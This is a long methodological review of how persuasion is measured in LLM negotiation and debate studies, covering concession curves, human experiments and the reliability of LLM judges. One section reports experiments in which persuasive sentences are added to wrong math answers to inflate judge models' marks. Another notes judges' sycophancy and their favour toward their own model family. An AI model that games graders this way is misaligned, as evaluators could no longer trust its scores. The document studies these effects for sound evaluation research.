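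As a further check, the researchers had persuadees choose their position from a list of written options. On debatable claims, the chosen position was on the same side as the final score at least 92% of the time. On false claims, this was true 98% of the time for GPT-4o-mini but only 69% for Llama-3.3-70B.

### Concession measures

In a price negotiation, the simplest measure of movement is the concession rate:

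concession rate = (previous offer − new offer) / (previous offer − own limit)

A rice seller that can go no lower than $1.00 and drops its price from $1.80 to $1.60 gives up 20 of the 80 cents it could concede, or 25%. The buyer's argument may have caused this, but so could an approaching deadline or the seller's habit of dropping 20 cents every round.

*LLM Rationalis?* describes the whole sequence of offers with a curve. For each party, the researchers fit

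offer in round *x* = *d* + *b* × tanh(*ax* − *c*)

The tanh function is S-shaped and runs from −1 to 1, so it can describe a party that holds firm, gives way quickly and then holds firm again. Here *d* is the middle of the party's range of offers, *b* is half the total distance it moves, *a* sets how abruptly it moves, and *c* sets when it moves.

Burstiness measures how fast the party concedes at its fastest. On the fitted curve, this is the size of *a* times *b*. The researchers first rescale both numbers to run from 0 to 1 across all the negotiations they fitted, so adding another model to the data can change every party's burstiness.

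The Concession-Rigidity Index measures how much of the negotiation lies outside the fast stretch. With *T* rounds, it is

CRI = 1 − 1.32 / (|*a*| × *T*)

In a six-round negotiation, an abrupt curve with *a* = 1 has a CRI of 0.78, and a gradual one with *a* = 0.3 has a CRI of 0.27. The number 1.32 comes from the distance between the two points where the curve bends most sharply. The equation printed in the derivation gives 1.76, but 1.32 is correct for those points. The CRI can be negative for a very gradual curve, although the researchers describe it as running from 0 to 1.

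When they present their results, they describe the CRI differently, as the fraction of turns in which a party repeats its offer or refuses to concede. A party that drops its price by the same amount every round never repeats an offer, and it is flexible by both definitions. But a party that never moves has a rigidity of 1 by the second definition and can have almost any value by the first, because a flat line fits equally well with any *a* as long as *b* is zero.

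The curves are also fitted to little data. The negotiations lasted five or six rounds on average, and each curve has four adjustable parameters. Human buyers had a median CRI of 0.64, and GPT-4.1-mini buyers had 0.008. A gap that large probably reflects a real difference in pacing, but small gaps between models may not.

None of these measures by itself shows that words had an effect. The study comes closest to testing this by comparing negotiations in natural language with ones that allowed only offers. The median price differed between the two by at most $500, in a bargaining zone of $10,000, for people and for all four models. But each model bargained with itself, so one side's persuasive messages could have offset the other's.

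Average offers over time can also mislead, because negotiations end at different times and for different reasons. *Cross-Lingual Persona Effects in LLM Negotiation* (2026), which compares bargaining in English and Korean, plots average buyer and seller offers but treats the curves as purely descriptive for this reason. If the most generous buyers settle early, for instance, the average bid in later rounds comes from the less generous ones, and buyers may seem to become less generous even though no individual buyer has.

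### Turning knowledge into better offers

A concession can be a good move if it wins something more valuable in return. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, tested whether agents make such trades. Their agents, each with its own random priorities, negotiated ten terms of a car sale, including the price, delivery date, model and warranty. In some conditions, the researchers gave one or both agents a ranked list of what the other side wanted.

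They computed two numbers each time an agent revised its offer:

- concession toward the counterpart = the sum of all changes in the direction the agent believes the other side prefers
- own gain = the average change in the agent's most important terms, with changes in its favour counted as positive

The agent's beliefs come from its written reasoning. Suppose, with invented numbers and every term on a scale from 0 to 1, that a seller cuts the price by 0.10 and brings delivery forward by 0.20 because it thinks the buyer wants both. Its concession is 0.10 + 0.20 = 0.30. Suppose also that the seller's own top terms are the price and the trade-in allowance, and that it lowers the allowance by 0.04. Its own gain is then (−0.10 + 0.04) / 2 = −0.03, a net loss because the lower allowance only partly offsets the price cut.

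By the middle of the negotiation, agents with a list described the other side's priorities fairly accurately. But when they conceded, their own gain was typically near zero or negative. This follows partly from the definitions, because the buyer and seller always want opposite things on price, so a price cut counts as both a concession and a loss. But price made up only 17% of the buyer's utility, which left plenty of room for trades on other terms.

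Informed sellers also did no better in the final deals. With Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, giving only the seller a list raised the buyer's average utility by 0.069 on a scale from 0 to 1 and lowered the seller's by 0.044. The seller's loss is less than twice its standard error, so it could be due to chance.

The buyer's gain is also uncertain. The averages appear to cover only completed deals, and the failure rate rose from 13% to 22% when the seller had the list. If failures count as zero, the buyer averages about 0.56 across 100 negotiations whether or not the seller has the list, while the seller drops from 0.39 to 0.31 with it. In a replication with DeepSeek-R1, the failure rate hardly changed, and the buyer's gain of 0.070 does not disappear when failures count as zero. Neither model's sellers gained from knowing what the buyer wanted.

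The researchers also had both agents write down, before each offer, what they would give and what they would ask for in return. This made individual offers look more strategic, but the deals were no more efficient. Among informed Qwen agents, failures rose from 13% to 20%.

These experiments have control conditions, so they can show effects of information and planning, but not of wording, because the agents' messages and offers both changed freely. The link between first and final prices is even weaker evidence. Over 123 negotiations about a sedan, the final price closely tracked the first price anyone proposed and had little to do with how much either side cared about price. Cosentino and colleagues take this as a sign of anchoring, which an experimenter could test by assigning the opening prices at random.

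### Human listeners

A researcher can return a model to the same point in a conversation and try another message, but can't do this with a person. Studies with people instead assign participants to conditions at random, and the control group has to be large enough to give a reliable baseline. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026), three groups moved clearly further toward the persuader's side than the control group, but the control group had only nine members.

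In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) gave 888 people a quiz of ten two-choice questions and paid them for correct answers. Of these, 180 worked alone, 354 chatted with a human persuader, and 354 chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024. For each question, the persuader had to argue for either the right or the wrong answer, chosen at random. The human persuaders earned money when they succeeded.

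Quiz takers chose Claude's recommended answer 67.5% of the time and human persuaders' recommended answer 59.9% of the time. But these compliance rates include people who would have chosen that answer anyway. The control group, who worked alone, got 70.2% right, so a persuader who always argued for the correct answer would have a compliance rate of about 70% even if everyone ignored them. Comparing results with the control group removes this problem.

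| Persuader | Accuracy when arguing for the right answer | Accuracy when arguing for the wrong answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% (+12.2 points) | 55.1% (−15.1 points) | 27.3 points |
| Paid humans | 78.0% (+7.8 points) | 62.4% (−7.8 points) | 15.6 points |

The figures in brackets compare each group with the people who worked alone, so they include any effect of having someone to chat with, such as thinking longer about the question. The last column, which is not from the study, largely excludes that effect because quiz takers had the same partner in both cases and only the side the partner argued for changed. By that measure, Claude moved answers almost twice as much as the paid humans did.

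The experiment doesn't show that Claude's arguments were better. Claude wrote about 70 words per question, while the human persuaders wrote about 14. It also used more absolute terms, such as "completely" and "totally", which were associated with higher compliance. In a follow-up with the Chinese model DeepSeek v3, overall compliance was not clearly higher than with the human persuaders from the first experiment.

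Quiz takers also learned from experience. Claude's lead over human persuaders was about 13 points on the first question and shrank by about one point with each further question, mainly because of questions where Claude argued for the wrong answer. After quiz takers had stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer while Claude argued against it, they complied with Claude 60.5% of the time, compared with 72.6% otherwise. Compliance with human persuaders showed no similar drop.

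A fixed-offer test with a model counterpart would miss this kind of learning across encounters, because every answer starts from the same saved point. The test measures a message's effect on a counterpart with one particular history. A human buyer who has caught a sales agent in a false claim may discount its next message, even if the same words worked well on a fresh copy of a model.

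## Whether judge scores are repeatable

A claim that judge scores are reliable can mean that the same judge gives the same score twice, that different judges agree, that judges agree with people, or that people agree with each other. Researchers usually measure each with a different statistic.

| Comparison | Usual statistic | How to read it |
|---|---|---|
| One judge with itself | Variance across runs | 0 means every run gave the same score |
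| Several judges giving numbers | Intraclass correlation | The share of variation that comes from the texts rather than the raters |
| A judge with a person, using labels | Cohen's kappa | 0 is chance agreement, 1 is perfect |
| Several people, perhaps with missing ratings | Krippendorff's alpha | Same scale as kappa |

A judge's scores can be repeatable but uninformative. If a judge gives every message a 4, its scores never vary between runs, but they can't be used to tell the messages apart.

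### How the agreement statistics work

Here is how kappa corrects for chance. Suppose a judge and a person label the same 100 sales messages, and each calls 80 of them persuasive. They agree on 80 messages, 70 that both call persuasive and 10 that both call unpersuasive. But if both had handed out their labels at random, they would still have agreed on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% on average. Kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement they fill:

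kappa = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

If each had called only half the messages persuasive, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same 80% agreement would give a kappa of 0.60.

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of raters, and it can count scores of 4 and 5 as a smaller disagreement than scores of 1 and 5.

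Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judge models on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot answers that people had compared in pairs. Every judge's raw agreement with people was 34 to 41 points higher than its kappa. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest kappa, at 0.51, although it agreed with people 85% of the time.

Chance can't explain all of the gap between raw agreement and kappa. Chance agreement would have to be 69%, but it is close to 50% when two answers win about equally often. The raw figure leaves out pairs that people called a tie, while kappa seems to include them, so the two numbers are probably based on different sets of comparisons.

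### The same judge, run again

*Rating Roulette* (2025) had each judge compare the same MT-Bench answers three times. Alpha across the three runs was 0.265 for Llama 3.1 and 0.563 for Qwen 3, the most consistent judge. Qwen 3 gave the same verdict all three times in only 61.3% of cases.

Newer judge models are more likely to give the same verdict when asked twice. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, sent the same comparisons twice to five models from 2026. The models repeated between 91% and 98% of their verdicts on a varied set of user questions. Repeatability also depends on the temperature setting, which controls how randomly a model picks its words. Norman and colleagues cite earlier work in which judges repeated over 95% of their verdicts at a temperature of 0 but as few as 70% at a temperature of 1.

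Small variations between runs matter when agents have similar scores. *MÖVE* (2026), a German benchmark for public-sector uses of language models, repeated its judge-based scoring ten times with GPT-4o mini. The 95% confidence intervals for the average scores were 0.009 to 0.021 wide. These intervals are narrow enough to separate strong models from weak ones, but about as wide as the typical gap between models ranked next to each other.

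### What averaging does

If the errors in separate runs are independent, averaging *n* runs divides the random error by √*n*. Twenty runs, as in G-Eval, divide it by about 4.5. Averaging does not change a constant bias.

Suppose a large panel of people would rate a message 3.2 on average, and a judge's ratings of it average 3.8, with a standard deviation of 0.5 between runs. A single rating is typically off by √(0.6² + 0.5²) = 0.78 points. The average of 20 ratings is typically off by 0.61, and more runs cannot reduce this error below 0.60.

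In the merchant study, each merchant's average is based on about 30,000 ratings. If single ratings varied by 0.5 points, the random rating error in a merchant's average would be only about 0.003. Running the judge again would therefore hardly change the 0.07-point lead of the distilled 8b merchant over the prompted 405b. But if the judge favours recognisable tactics, repeated runs would not remove that bias. A fresh set of negotiations might also change the averages, and rating the old messages again would not measure that change.

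Averaging over different judges can remove a bias that only some of them have. It helps less than one might hope, because judges tend to make the same mistakes. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), majority votes did not reliably improve on a single judge for this reason. If the errors of *n* equally accurate judges have a correlation of *r*, averaging their scores reduces error only as much as this number of independent judges would:

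*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

With a correlation of 0.5, five judges are worth 1.7 independent ones, and no number of judges is worth more than two.

### How much judges differ from each other

The most detailed evidence on repeatability comes from essay marking. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models mark 977 Brazilian practice-exam essays three times each, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The variation in the marks came from four sources.

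| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Differences between essays and their topics | 60% |
| Some judges being stricter than others overall | 17% |
| Judges disagreeing about particular essays or topics | 15% |
| The same judge varying between runs | 8% |

The intraclass correlation for a single mark is 0.60 for absolute agreement and 60/83, or 0.72, for consistency, which ignores differences in how strict the judges are overall. Running the same judge repeatedly reduces only one source of variance, which accounts for 8% of the total.

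Llama 3.3 70B marked essays 30 points above the human marks on average, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked them 189 points below. Their correlations with the human marks were still almost the same, 0.50 and 0.53, because a constant difference in marks doesn't affect a correlation.

Researchers can correct for a judge's strictness by having people score a sample. Adjusting each judge's average to match 100 human-marked essays reduced the typical error from 191 points to 160. Most of the error remained because the adjustment can't remove disagreements about particular essays.

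How much judges of persuasion agree depends on what they have to decide. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026), eight models judged whether an argument would change a belief, and the kappas between pairs of models ranged from 0.190 to 0.548. When two models labelled which persuasion strategy a text used, their kappa was 0.817. On changes of belief, the models agreed more with each other than with people, which suggests that judges can share errors.

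### Do judges agree with people about persuasion?

Bamberger, Saenger and colleagues (2026), in *STATe-of-Thoughts*, compared GPT-5-mini with 288 people. Each person read ten pairs of arguments for banning single-use plastics and chose the more persuasive argument in each. There were 50 pairs, so each pair received about 58 votes.

Two people who saw the same pair agreed 56.0% of the time, barely better than guessing, and alpha was 0.118. The judge matched the majority on 72.0% of the pairs. The combined opinion of dozens of people is a much steadier target than one other person's opinion, so the judge's higher figure doesn't show that it recognises persuasive arguments better than people do.

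Suppose that in every pair of arguments, 65% of people prefer the same one. Two people chosen at random then agree with each other 0.65² + 0.35² = 54.5% of the time, but each agrees with the majority 65% of the time, so the same people's agreement rate differs by about ten points depending on which comparison is used.

The average person in the study matched the majority 65.2% of the time, so that is the fair baseline for the judge's 72.0%. The judge's lead is uncertain because its score comes from 36 pairs out of 50, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 58% to 83%.

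If the majorities were equally large in the pairs the judge got right and the pairs it got wrong, the judge would agree with a randomly chosen voter 0.72 × 0.652 + 0.28 × 0.348 = 57% of the time. Two people agree almost as often, 56% of the time.

Bamberger and colleagues also report that the judge matched the other voters at least as well as a left-out person did in 84.1% of comparisons. This percentage is high partly because it includes every case in which the judge and the person made the same choice. Under the same calculation, a judge that tossed a coin would score about 67%, and another person would score about 78%. On this topic, GPT-5-mini seems to predict the majority's choice about as well as one more person would, and perhaps somewhat better.

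*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) examined the same problem in ratings of computer code and its documentation. The study compared each human rater's scores with the median of the other raters' scores. By that standard, the judges that earlier studies had reported as best did worse overall than people on all three sets of ratings.

Some judges appeared to outperform people on the items people disagreed about most. For code summaries, the researchers put a left-out person in the judge's place, and that person also appeared to outperform the panel. This happened because the researchers had selected items that the panel members disagreed about. Selecting items this way lowers the panel members' agreement with each other, but not necessarily an outsider's agreement with the panel.

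People often disagree about how persuasive something is. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (2026) reports an alpha of 0.188 for crowdsourced choices of the more persuasive of two parties. The ranking of the 22 parties was still stable, because individual disagreements largely cancel out over many votes. So a judge could be useful for ranking agents over hundreds of dialogues even if its verdict on any one dialogue means little.

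People agree more with each other, and judges agree more with people, when the question is concrete. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), where raters decided whether a response broke a specific rule, kappa was 0.76 between people and 0.71 between people and the judge. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found the same pattern in 14 replicated studies. In the seven studies where people agreed more, the average alpha between people was 0.61, and all but one of the models had alphas between 0.47 and 0.64 with people. In the other seven, the average alpha between people was 0.28, and those same models had alphas between 0.29 and 0.44 with people.

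### Labelling tactics in Diplomacy

A researcher can ask which tactics a message contains instead of how persuasive it is. Li, Ng and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, tested this on Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate alliances through private messages. Three of the researchers labelled 128 messages for eight tactics, including reasoning, rapport, compliments, apologies and reassurance. Three small models then labelled the same messages using four different prompts.

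The experts' agreement with each other was 0.678 on Gwet's AC1, another statistic that corrects for chance. On average, the models agreed moderately with the experts, while crowd workers from an earlier study agreed with the experts much less. The prompt affected agreement more than the choice of model did. Instructions raised agreement, and adding examples of each tactic raised it further. Qwen-3-8B did best with both.

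Measured by AC1, an agreement statistic, the models did well on apologies and compliments and worst on messages that express personal thoughts. But AC1 can be much higher than kappa when a tactic is rare. Suppose two raters each find an apology in 5 of 100 messages, but only two of those messages are the same. They agree on 94 messages, including 92 in which neither finds an apology. Kappa is 0.37, while AC1 is 0.93. The researchers chose AC1 because their labels were unbalanced, so these scores aren't comparable with kappas from other studies.

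The validation is also small. The researchers compared 12 combinations of model and prompt on the same 128 messages, so the best combination would probably do slightly worse on new messages. The result supports using a model to count tactics more than to judge how well they work.

### JUDGE-BENCH and variation across tasks

A judge that agrees with people on one task may not do so on another. In *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) compared 11 models with human ratings on JUDGE-BENCH, a collection of 20 datasets. For tasks with labels, GPT-4o's kappa averaged 0.28, ranging from −0.24 on a set of conversations rated for safety to 0.84 on a test of how well answers follow instructions. For tasks with numerical ratings, its average rank correlation with people was 0.50.

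Disagreement among people doesn't explain all of this variation. In one set of labeled chat replies, GPT-4o's average kappa with the combined human ratings was 0.05, compared with 0.58 for individual people. For recipes, the model's rank correlation with the combined ratings was 0.78, compared with 0.65 for individual people.

Two of the patterns matter for negotiation. The models' agreement with people was consistently low on how engaging a text was, which depends on the reader's reaction, as persuasiveness does. All the models also agreed with people less about machine-written text than about human-written text, and most studies of negotiating agents ask judges to rate machine-written text.

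The models in JUDGE-BENCH are old, but newer ones also vary by task. In the tests by Norman and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 had a kappa of 0.49 on human preferences between chatbot answers and 0.88 on questions with an objectively correct answer. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 judges on the preferences but twentieth on the questions. A high score on a general test of judges is therefore a poor substitute for checking the judge on negotiation transcripts.

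### Order and length

When a judge compares two dialogues, its choice may depend on which comes first. Lukassen and colleagues measured this effect using pairs of answers. They counted the verdicts that changed when they swapped the two answers, then subtracted the changes they got from resending the same prompt. For two older OpenAI judges, swapping changed 37 and 21 more verdicts per 100 than resending did. For the five judges from 2026, the difference was at most 6 per 100.

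At least one current model still shows order effects. *When the Judge Changes* reports that MiniMax-M2.7 changed 14.7% of its verdicts after the order was swapped. That figure includes random changes and comes from a different test, so it isn't directly comparable with the 6 per 100. Verdicts that change after a swap are also less trustworthy. For the four judges in *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), the verdict in the original order matched the reference answer 60% to 69% of the time when it stayed the same after a swap, but only 47% to 51% when it changed.

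Repeating a prompt with the dialogues in the same order can't reveal a judge's bias toward one position. Norman and colleagues found two judges, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, that had repeatability above 0.95 but chose one position far more often than the other. Qwen chose one position about 69% of the time. Randomising the order of the dialogues keeps this bias from favouring one agent, but the bias still adds noise.

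The evidence on whether answer length biases judges is mixed. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between the length of an answer and the verdict for any of their 21 judges. This is surprising because longer answers are often more complete, so even a fair judge should prefer some of them. Lukassen and colleagues took the better of two answers and padded it with unnecessary words. All five judges from 2026 turned against the padded answer often enough to count as biased, while GPT-3.5 Turbo had tended to favour padding.

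Length may matter more for persuasive text. Bamberger and colleagues used three judge models to rank arguments on five topics. Length alone accounted for 20% to 63% of the variation in their rankings, depending on the topic and the writing method. This doesn't prove bias, since a longer argument can make more good points, but an agent may score higher simply by writing more. Comparisons of talkative and terse agents should therefore take length into account.

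### Preference for the judge's own model family

A judge may also favour text from its own model family, such as Claude or GPT. A high rating for a related model isn't enough to show this bias, because that model's text may be better. *Play Favorites* (2025) therefore used human ratings to control for quality. GPT judges and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated their own text and text from other models in their families. Controlling for length made little difference. Llama 3 8B, however, underrated its own text.

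*Who Judges Matters* (2026) uses judges from several model families to rate text from several families, but no judge rates its own output. In an invented example, a GPT judge gives GPT sellers an average of 4.2 and Claude sellers 3.8, while a Claude judge gives both 3.9. The GPT judge favours GPT sellers by 0.4 points more than the Claude judge does. This comparison cancels out the judges' overall strictness and any difference in quality that both judges recognise. It can't show which judge is biased, so human ratings are still necessary.

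### Rubric wording and model updates

Sunkavalli also rewrote the marking instructions without intending to change their meaning. The judges stayed in nearly the same order from strictest to most lenient with the Portuguese instructions, but about 12 of the 55 pairs of judges changed places with the English ones. A claim that one judge is stricter than another may therefore hold only for a particular wording of the instructions.

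Updating a judge model can change its scores substantially. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models, and the average mark changed in all five. On a 1,000-point scale, marks fell by 133 points from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 and rose by 125 from Amazon's Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite. A 133-point drop is equivalent to about half a point on a scale from 1 to 5. In the merchant study, that would be more than the gap between the prompted and distilled 8b merchants.

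A developer who scores last year's agent with one version of a judge and this year's agent with a newer version could easily mistake a change in the judge for a change in the agent. Rescoring the old transcripts with the newer version guards against this. In Sunkavalli's tests, 20 essays scored by both versions were usually enough to detect four of the five changes, while the smallest change, 19 points, required about 100 essays. Researchers can't count on being able to rerun an old judge, because the provider may withdraw it, as happened with Claude Sonnet 4 during the study.

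### Persuasive phrases in mathematics answers

Persuasive language could influence a judge and distort its ratings of any text that contains it. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Can You Trick the Grader?*, tested for this effect in mathematics, where the tone of an answer shouldn't affect its mark. They took questions from six tests, had GPT-4o write solutions containing errors, and asked 14 judges to mark each solution from 0 to 5. They then added persuasive sentences to the solutions without changing the mathematics.

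The sentences used seven techniques. Two were appeals to authority (an expert had validated the answer) and to consistency (the judge had supported this kind of reasoning before). The others were flattering the judge, appealing to its identity as a logical model, mentioning how many people agreed, and asking for credit or sympathy for the effort involved.

The detailed results cover four judges, which makes 24 combinations of judge and test for each technique. Asking for credit for effort raised the average mark in 23 of them, and appeals to consistency did so in 22. The largest increase was 8%, when an appeal to consistency raised GPT-3.5's average on one test from 3.88 to 4.19.

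The typical effect was smaller than the researchers' averages for each technique, which include only the cases in which the mark went up. Over all 24 cases, appeals to consistency raised marks by about 3.2%, or roughly a tenth of a point. Claims about majority opinion lowered marks by about 0.7% on average, although the researchers report a 1.4% increase for the cases in which marks rose. GPT-4o gave lower marks on all six tests when an answer mentioned majority support, and on five of the six when the answer asked for sympathy.

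The experiment also compared adding a persuasive sentence only with adding nothing. A neutral sentence of the same length would have shown how much of the effect came from adding any text at all. But the techniques had different effects, so the content of the sentences must have mattered.

In tests with Qwen 2.5 14B as the judge, telling it to ignore persuasion reduced the effect of some techniques but not others. Asking it to explain its reasoning, also meant as a safeguard, tended to increase the effect, because its explanations included the persuasive claims. When it compared pairs of solutions, adding an appeal to consistency to one set of solutions raised that set's win rate from 36% to 42%.

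The judges in this experiment are no longer current, but newer ones are still sensitive to style. Lukassen and colleagues found that emotional rewriting and invented citations affected judges from 2026 as much as older ones. A citation could also count against the answer that contained it. Some of the effect of emotional rewriting may be legitimate, since it could have made the answers less clear.

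A persuasive phrase should be able to raise a judge's score for persuasiveness, whereas any change it makes to a mark in mathematics is an error. But the score may reflect the phrase's effect on the judge instead of its likely effect on the counterpart. A judge that responds strongly to appeals to consistency may overrate a seller that uses them, even if buyers ignore them. Ratings of other qualities, such as an agent's honesty, are closer to the mathematics case, because persuasive language might raise the score even if the agent is no more honest.

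An evaluator could test for this by adding to the transcript a sentence the buyer never saw, such as a remark that experts admire this seller's technique. The sentence can't have influenced the buyer, so any change in the judge's rating is an error. A neutral sentence in the same place would serve as the control.

### What a study should report

Most of these problems are cheap to check for. A study that relies on judge scores should report the following.

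- Repeated runs: the number of runs, the temperature and the variation between runs, together with a separate margin of error for the choice of negotiations.
- A second judge from another model family, with each judge's results shown separately. If the agents come from those same families, each judge should rate all of them.
- Both orders for every pairwise comparison, with the share of verdicts that changed.
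- A length control, such as a comparison of messages of similar length. The results without the control should also appear, because some of the extra length may be useful argument.
- A human-rated sample from the same kind of negotiation, with several raters per item. The study should compare both the judge and each left-out person with the remaining raters. Fifty pairs leave a margin of about 12 percentage points either way, and 400 pairs reduce it to about 4.
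- The exact version of the judge, the date and the full prompt, plus a fixed set of transcripts to score again whenever the judge or the wording changes.

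## Whether judged persuasiveness predicts actual persuasion

A judge can score a message consistently and still be wrong about whether it will persuade a counterpart. Advertisers and health campaigners faced this problem long before language models. They often show draft messages to a sample of people, ask how convincing each one is, and run the one with the highest rating. Communication researchers disagree about how often this method picks the most persuasive message.

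### Ratings by people

A fair test needs at least two messages, each with a rating and a measured effect, such as the change in attitude among people who saw it. The communication scholar Daniel O'Keefe reviewed 151 such pairs in 2018. The higher-rated message was more effective in 58% of pairs, which was not significantly different from chance. Across 35 studies, the rank correlation between ratings and effects averaged −0.05.

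If the pairs are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the 58% result runs from about 50% to 66%, so ratings may be slightly better than chance. Even at 66%, a campaigner who relied on the ratings would choose the weaker message about a third of the time.

Dillard, Weber and Vail (2007) had taken a more favourable view in *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*, concluding that ratings are valuable, especially when actual effects are difficult or impossible to measure. They combined 40 results and found an average correlation of 0.41 between people's ratings of a message and their attitudes, after correcting for measurement error. If each measure has a reliability of 0.8, for instance, an observed correlation of 0.33 becomes 0.33/0.8 = 0.41.

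Seth Noar and colleagues reviewed six studies that followed people after they rated anti-smoking messages. The ratings correlated 0.26 with intentions to quit and 0.20 with quitting.

### Two levels of correlation

Both sets of findings can be true because they are based on different comparisons. The correlations of 0.41, 0.26 and 0.20 come from comparing people, and mean that someone who rates a message highly is more likely to agree with it or act on it. O'Keefe's 58% comes from comparing messages, which is the comparison a campaigner needs when choosing between two drafts.

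O'Keefe uses an invented example to show how much judged and actual persuasiveness can differ. Three messages each go to four people, and each person rates the message and shows some effect.

| Message | Each person's rating and effect | Average rating | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (52, 48), (62, 58), (72, 68), (82, 78) | 67 | 63 |
| B | (50, 50), (60, 60), (70, 70), (80, 80) | 65 | 65 |
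| C | (48, 52), (58, 62), (68, 72), (78, 82) | 63 | 67 |

Ratings and effects have a correlation of 0.96 across the 12 people but a rank correlation of −1.00 across the three messages, so the highest-rated message is the least effective.

The first figure is so high because people differ much more than the messages do. A correlation is the covariance of two scores divided by the product of their standard deviations. The covariance here is 122.3, the sum of +125 from differences between people who saw the same message and −2.7 from differences between the messages, so the messages hardly affect it.

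O'Keefe suggests that ratings may reflect the raters more than the messages. A smoker who has already set a date for quitting is likely to find an anti-smoking advertisement convincing and to quit, while a committed smoker is likely to find it stupid and carry on smoking. Ratings would then predict quitting even if the advertisement had no effect on anyone. Several studies fit this explanation. Smokers who had tried to quit before rated anti-smoking messages higher, as did people who had never smoked.

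### The case for ratings

Researchers who defend ratings have tried to show that a message works partly because people find it persuasive. *Does perceived message effectiveness cause persuasion or vice versa?* (2007) reports five studies with 119 to 237 participants each, mostly about fear appeals and public service announcements. In all five, the data fit better with high ratings leading to persuasion than with persuasion leading to high ratings. But four of the five rely on statistical models of correlations across people, which cannot easily rule out a common cause such as readiness to change.

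More recent evidence comes from a randomised trial by Ma, Gottfredson and colleagues (2024), reported in *Examining the longitudinal relationship between perceived and actual message effectiveness*. Anti-vaping advertisements that participants rated more persuasive at the start led to lower susceptibility to vaping much later, and the ratings statistically accounted for the whole effect. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, cite this trial as evidence against O'Keefe's objection.

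The trial is better evidence than a correlation from a single survey, but it doesn't settle whether judged persuasiveness predicts actual persuasion. Researchers can randomly assign the advertisements people see but not the ratings they give, so participants who were already wary of vaping could have both rated the advertisements highly and avoided vaping. A trial that compares only a few messages is also a weak test of whether ratings rank messages correctly, however many people take part.

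Another option is to ask people about something closer to the outcome. *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes* examines 317 studies of 22 kinds of variation between messages, and finds that the variations had very similar relative effects on attitudes, intentions and behaviour. So a campaigner who can't wait to see who quits could give two groups different messages and compare how many people in each intend to quit. The campaigner would still need to measure the messages' effect on people, which ratings of the messages don't measure.

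Carrella and colleagues used a scale that included questions about intentions, such as whether the participant would click on the advertisement's link. In three studies with 432 to 669 participants, people gave higher scores to political advertisements that matched their personality, and a warning about targeting made no meaningful difference. The researchers conclude that targeted advertisements persuade better. But the scale combines liking, perceived persuasiveness and intentions, and the studies didn't measure whether anyone's political views changed.

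### The same problem with negotiating agents

O'Keefe's example applies to agents. Suppose A, B and C are selling agents that each bargain with four buyers. The first number in each pair is now a judge's score for the dialogue out of 100, and the second is the percentage of its available room that the buyer conceded. An evaluator who pooled the 12 dialogues would report that the judge's scores predict concessions, with a correlation of 0.96, and would then recommend agent A even though it won the smallest concessions.

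This can easily happen in practice, because counterparts often differ more than agents do. Sadab, Hasnain and colleagues (2026), in *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations*, had 15 agents play a game in which one agent, the holder, had $100 and instructions to keep as much of it as possible. The other, the requester, tried to raise money for a cause. Each agent played every other in both roles, for 1,049 games in total. The holder's identity explained 47% of the variation in the amount given, and the requester's identity explained 2%.

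These percentages limit what a correlation across games can show. A score that perfectly measured the requesters' average success, and nothing else, would have a correlation of only √0.02 = 0.14 with the amount transferred, while one that measured only how easily each holder gave way could reach √0.47 = 0.69. An evaluator who chose between the two scores by this correlation would therefore pick the one that doesn't measure persuasive skill.

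The contrast is weaker without the five most extreme agents (three holders that never lost and two agents that the researchers had trained to persuade). The shares are then 22% and 4%, and the correlations are 0.47 and 0.21.

To avoid this mistake, an evaluator should have every agent face the same counterparts, average the judge's scores and the concessions for each agent, and correlate the averages. A correlation of 0.5 needs at least about 16 agents to be statistically distinguishable from zero, so the conflicting ranks of the five merchants in the merchant study are weak evidence either way. The correlation of 0.576 between model and human ratings of satisfaction, mentioned earlier, comes from 228 individual cases rather than averages for each agent, so it doesn't show that the model would rank agents by satisfaction as people would.

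### Judge models and changes of opinion

Anthropic's *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models*, published in April 2024, found that when researchers tried to automate their persuasion test with models, the models' scores did not correlate well with the human ones. In the human test, people rated their support for a claim from 1 to 7, read an argument of about 250 words, and then rated their support again.

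They suggested three possible reasons. Models may favour arguments they wrote themselves, agree with any argument out of a general tendency to please, or lack the social understanding the task requires. All of this concerns models from 2024 or earlier.

The researchers gave no figure for the correlation, and noise in the human scores may have been part of the problem, since only three people evaluated each argument. Suppose the arguments' true effects have a standard deviation of 0.3 points, and people's reactions to the same argument have a standard deviation of 1 point. The average of three people's reactions would then have a correlation of only 0.46 with the true effect, so even a judge that scored every true effect exactly would appear mediocre.

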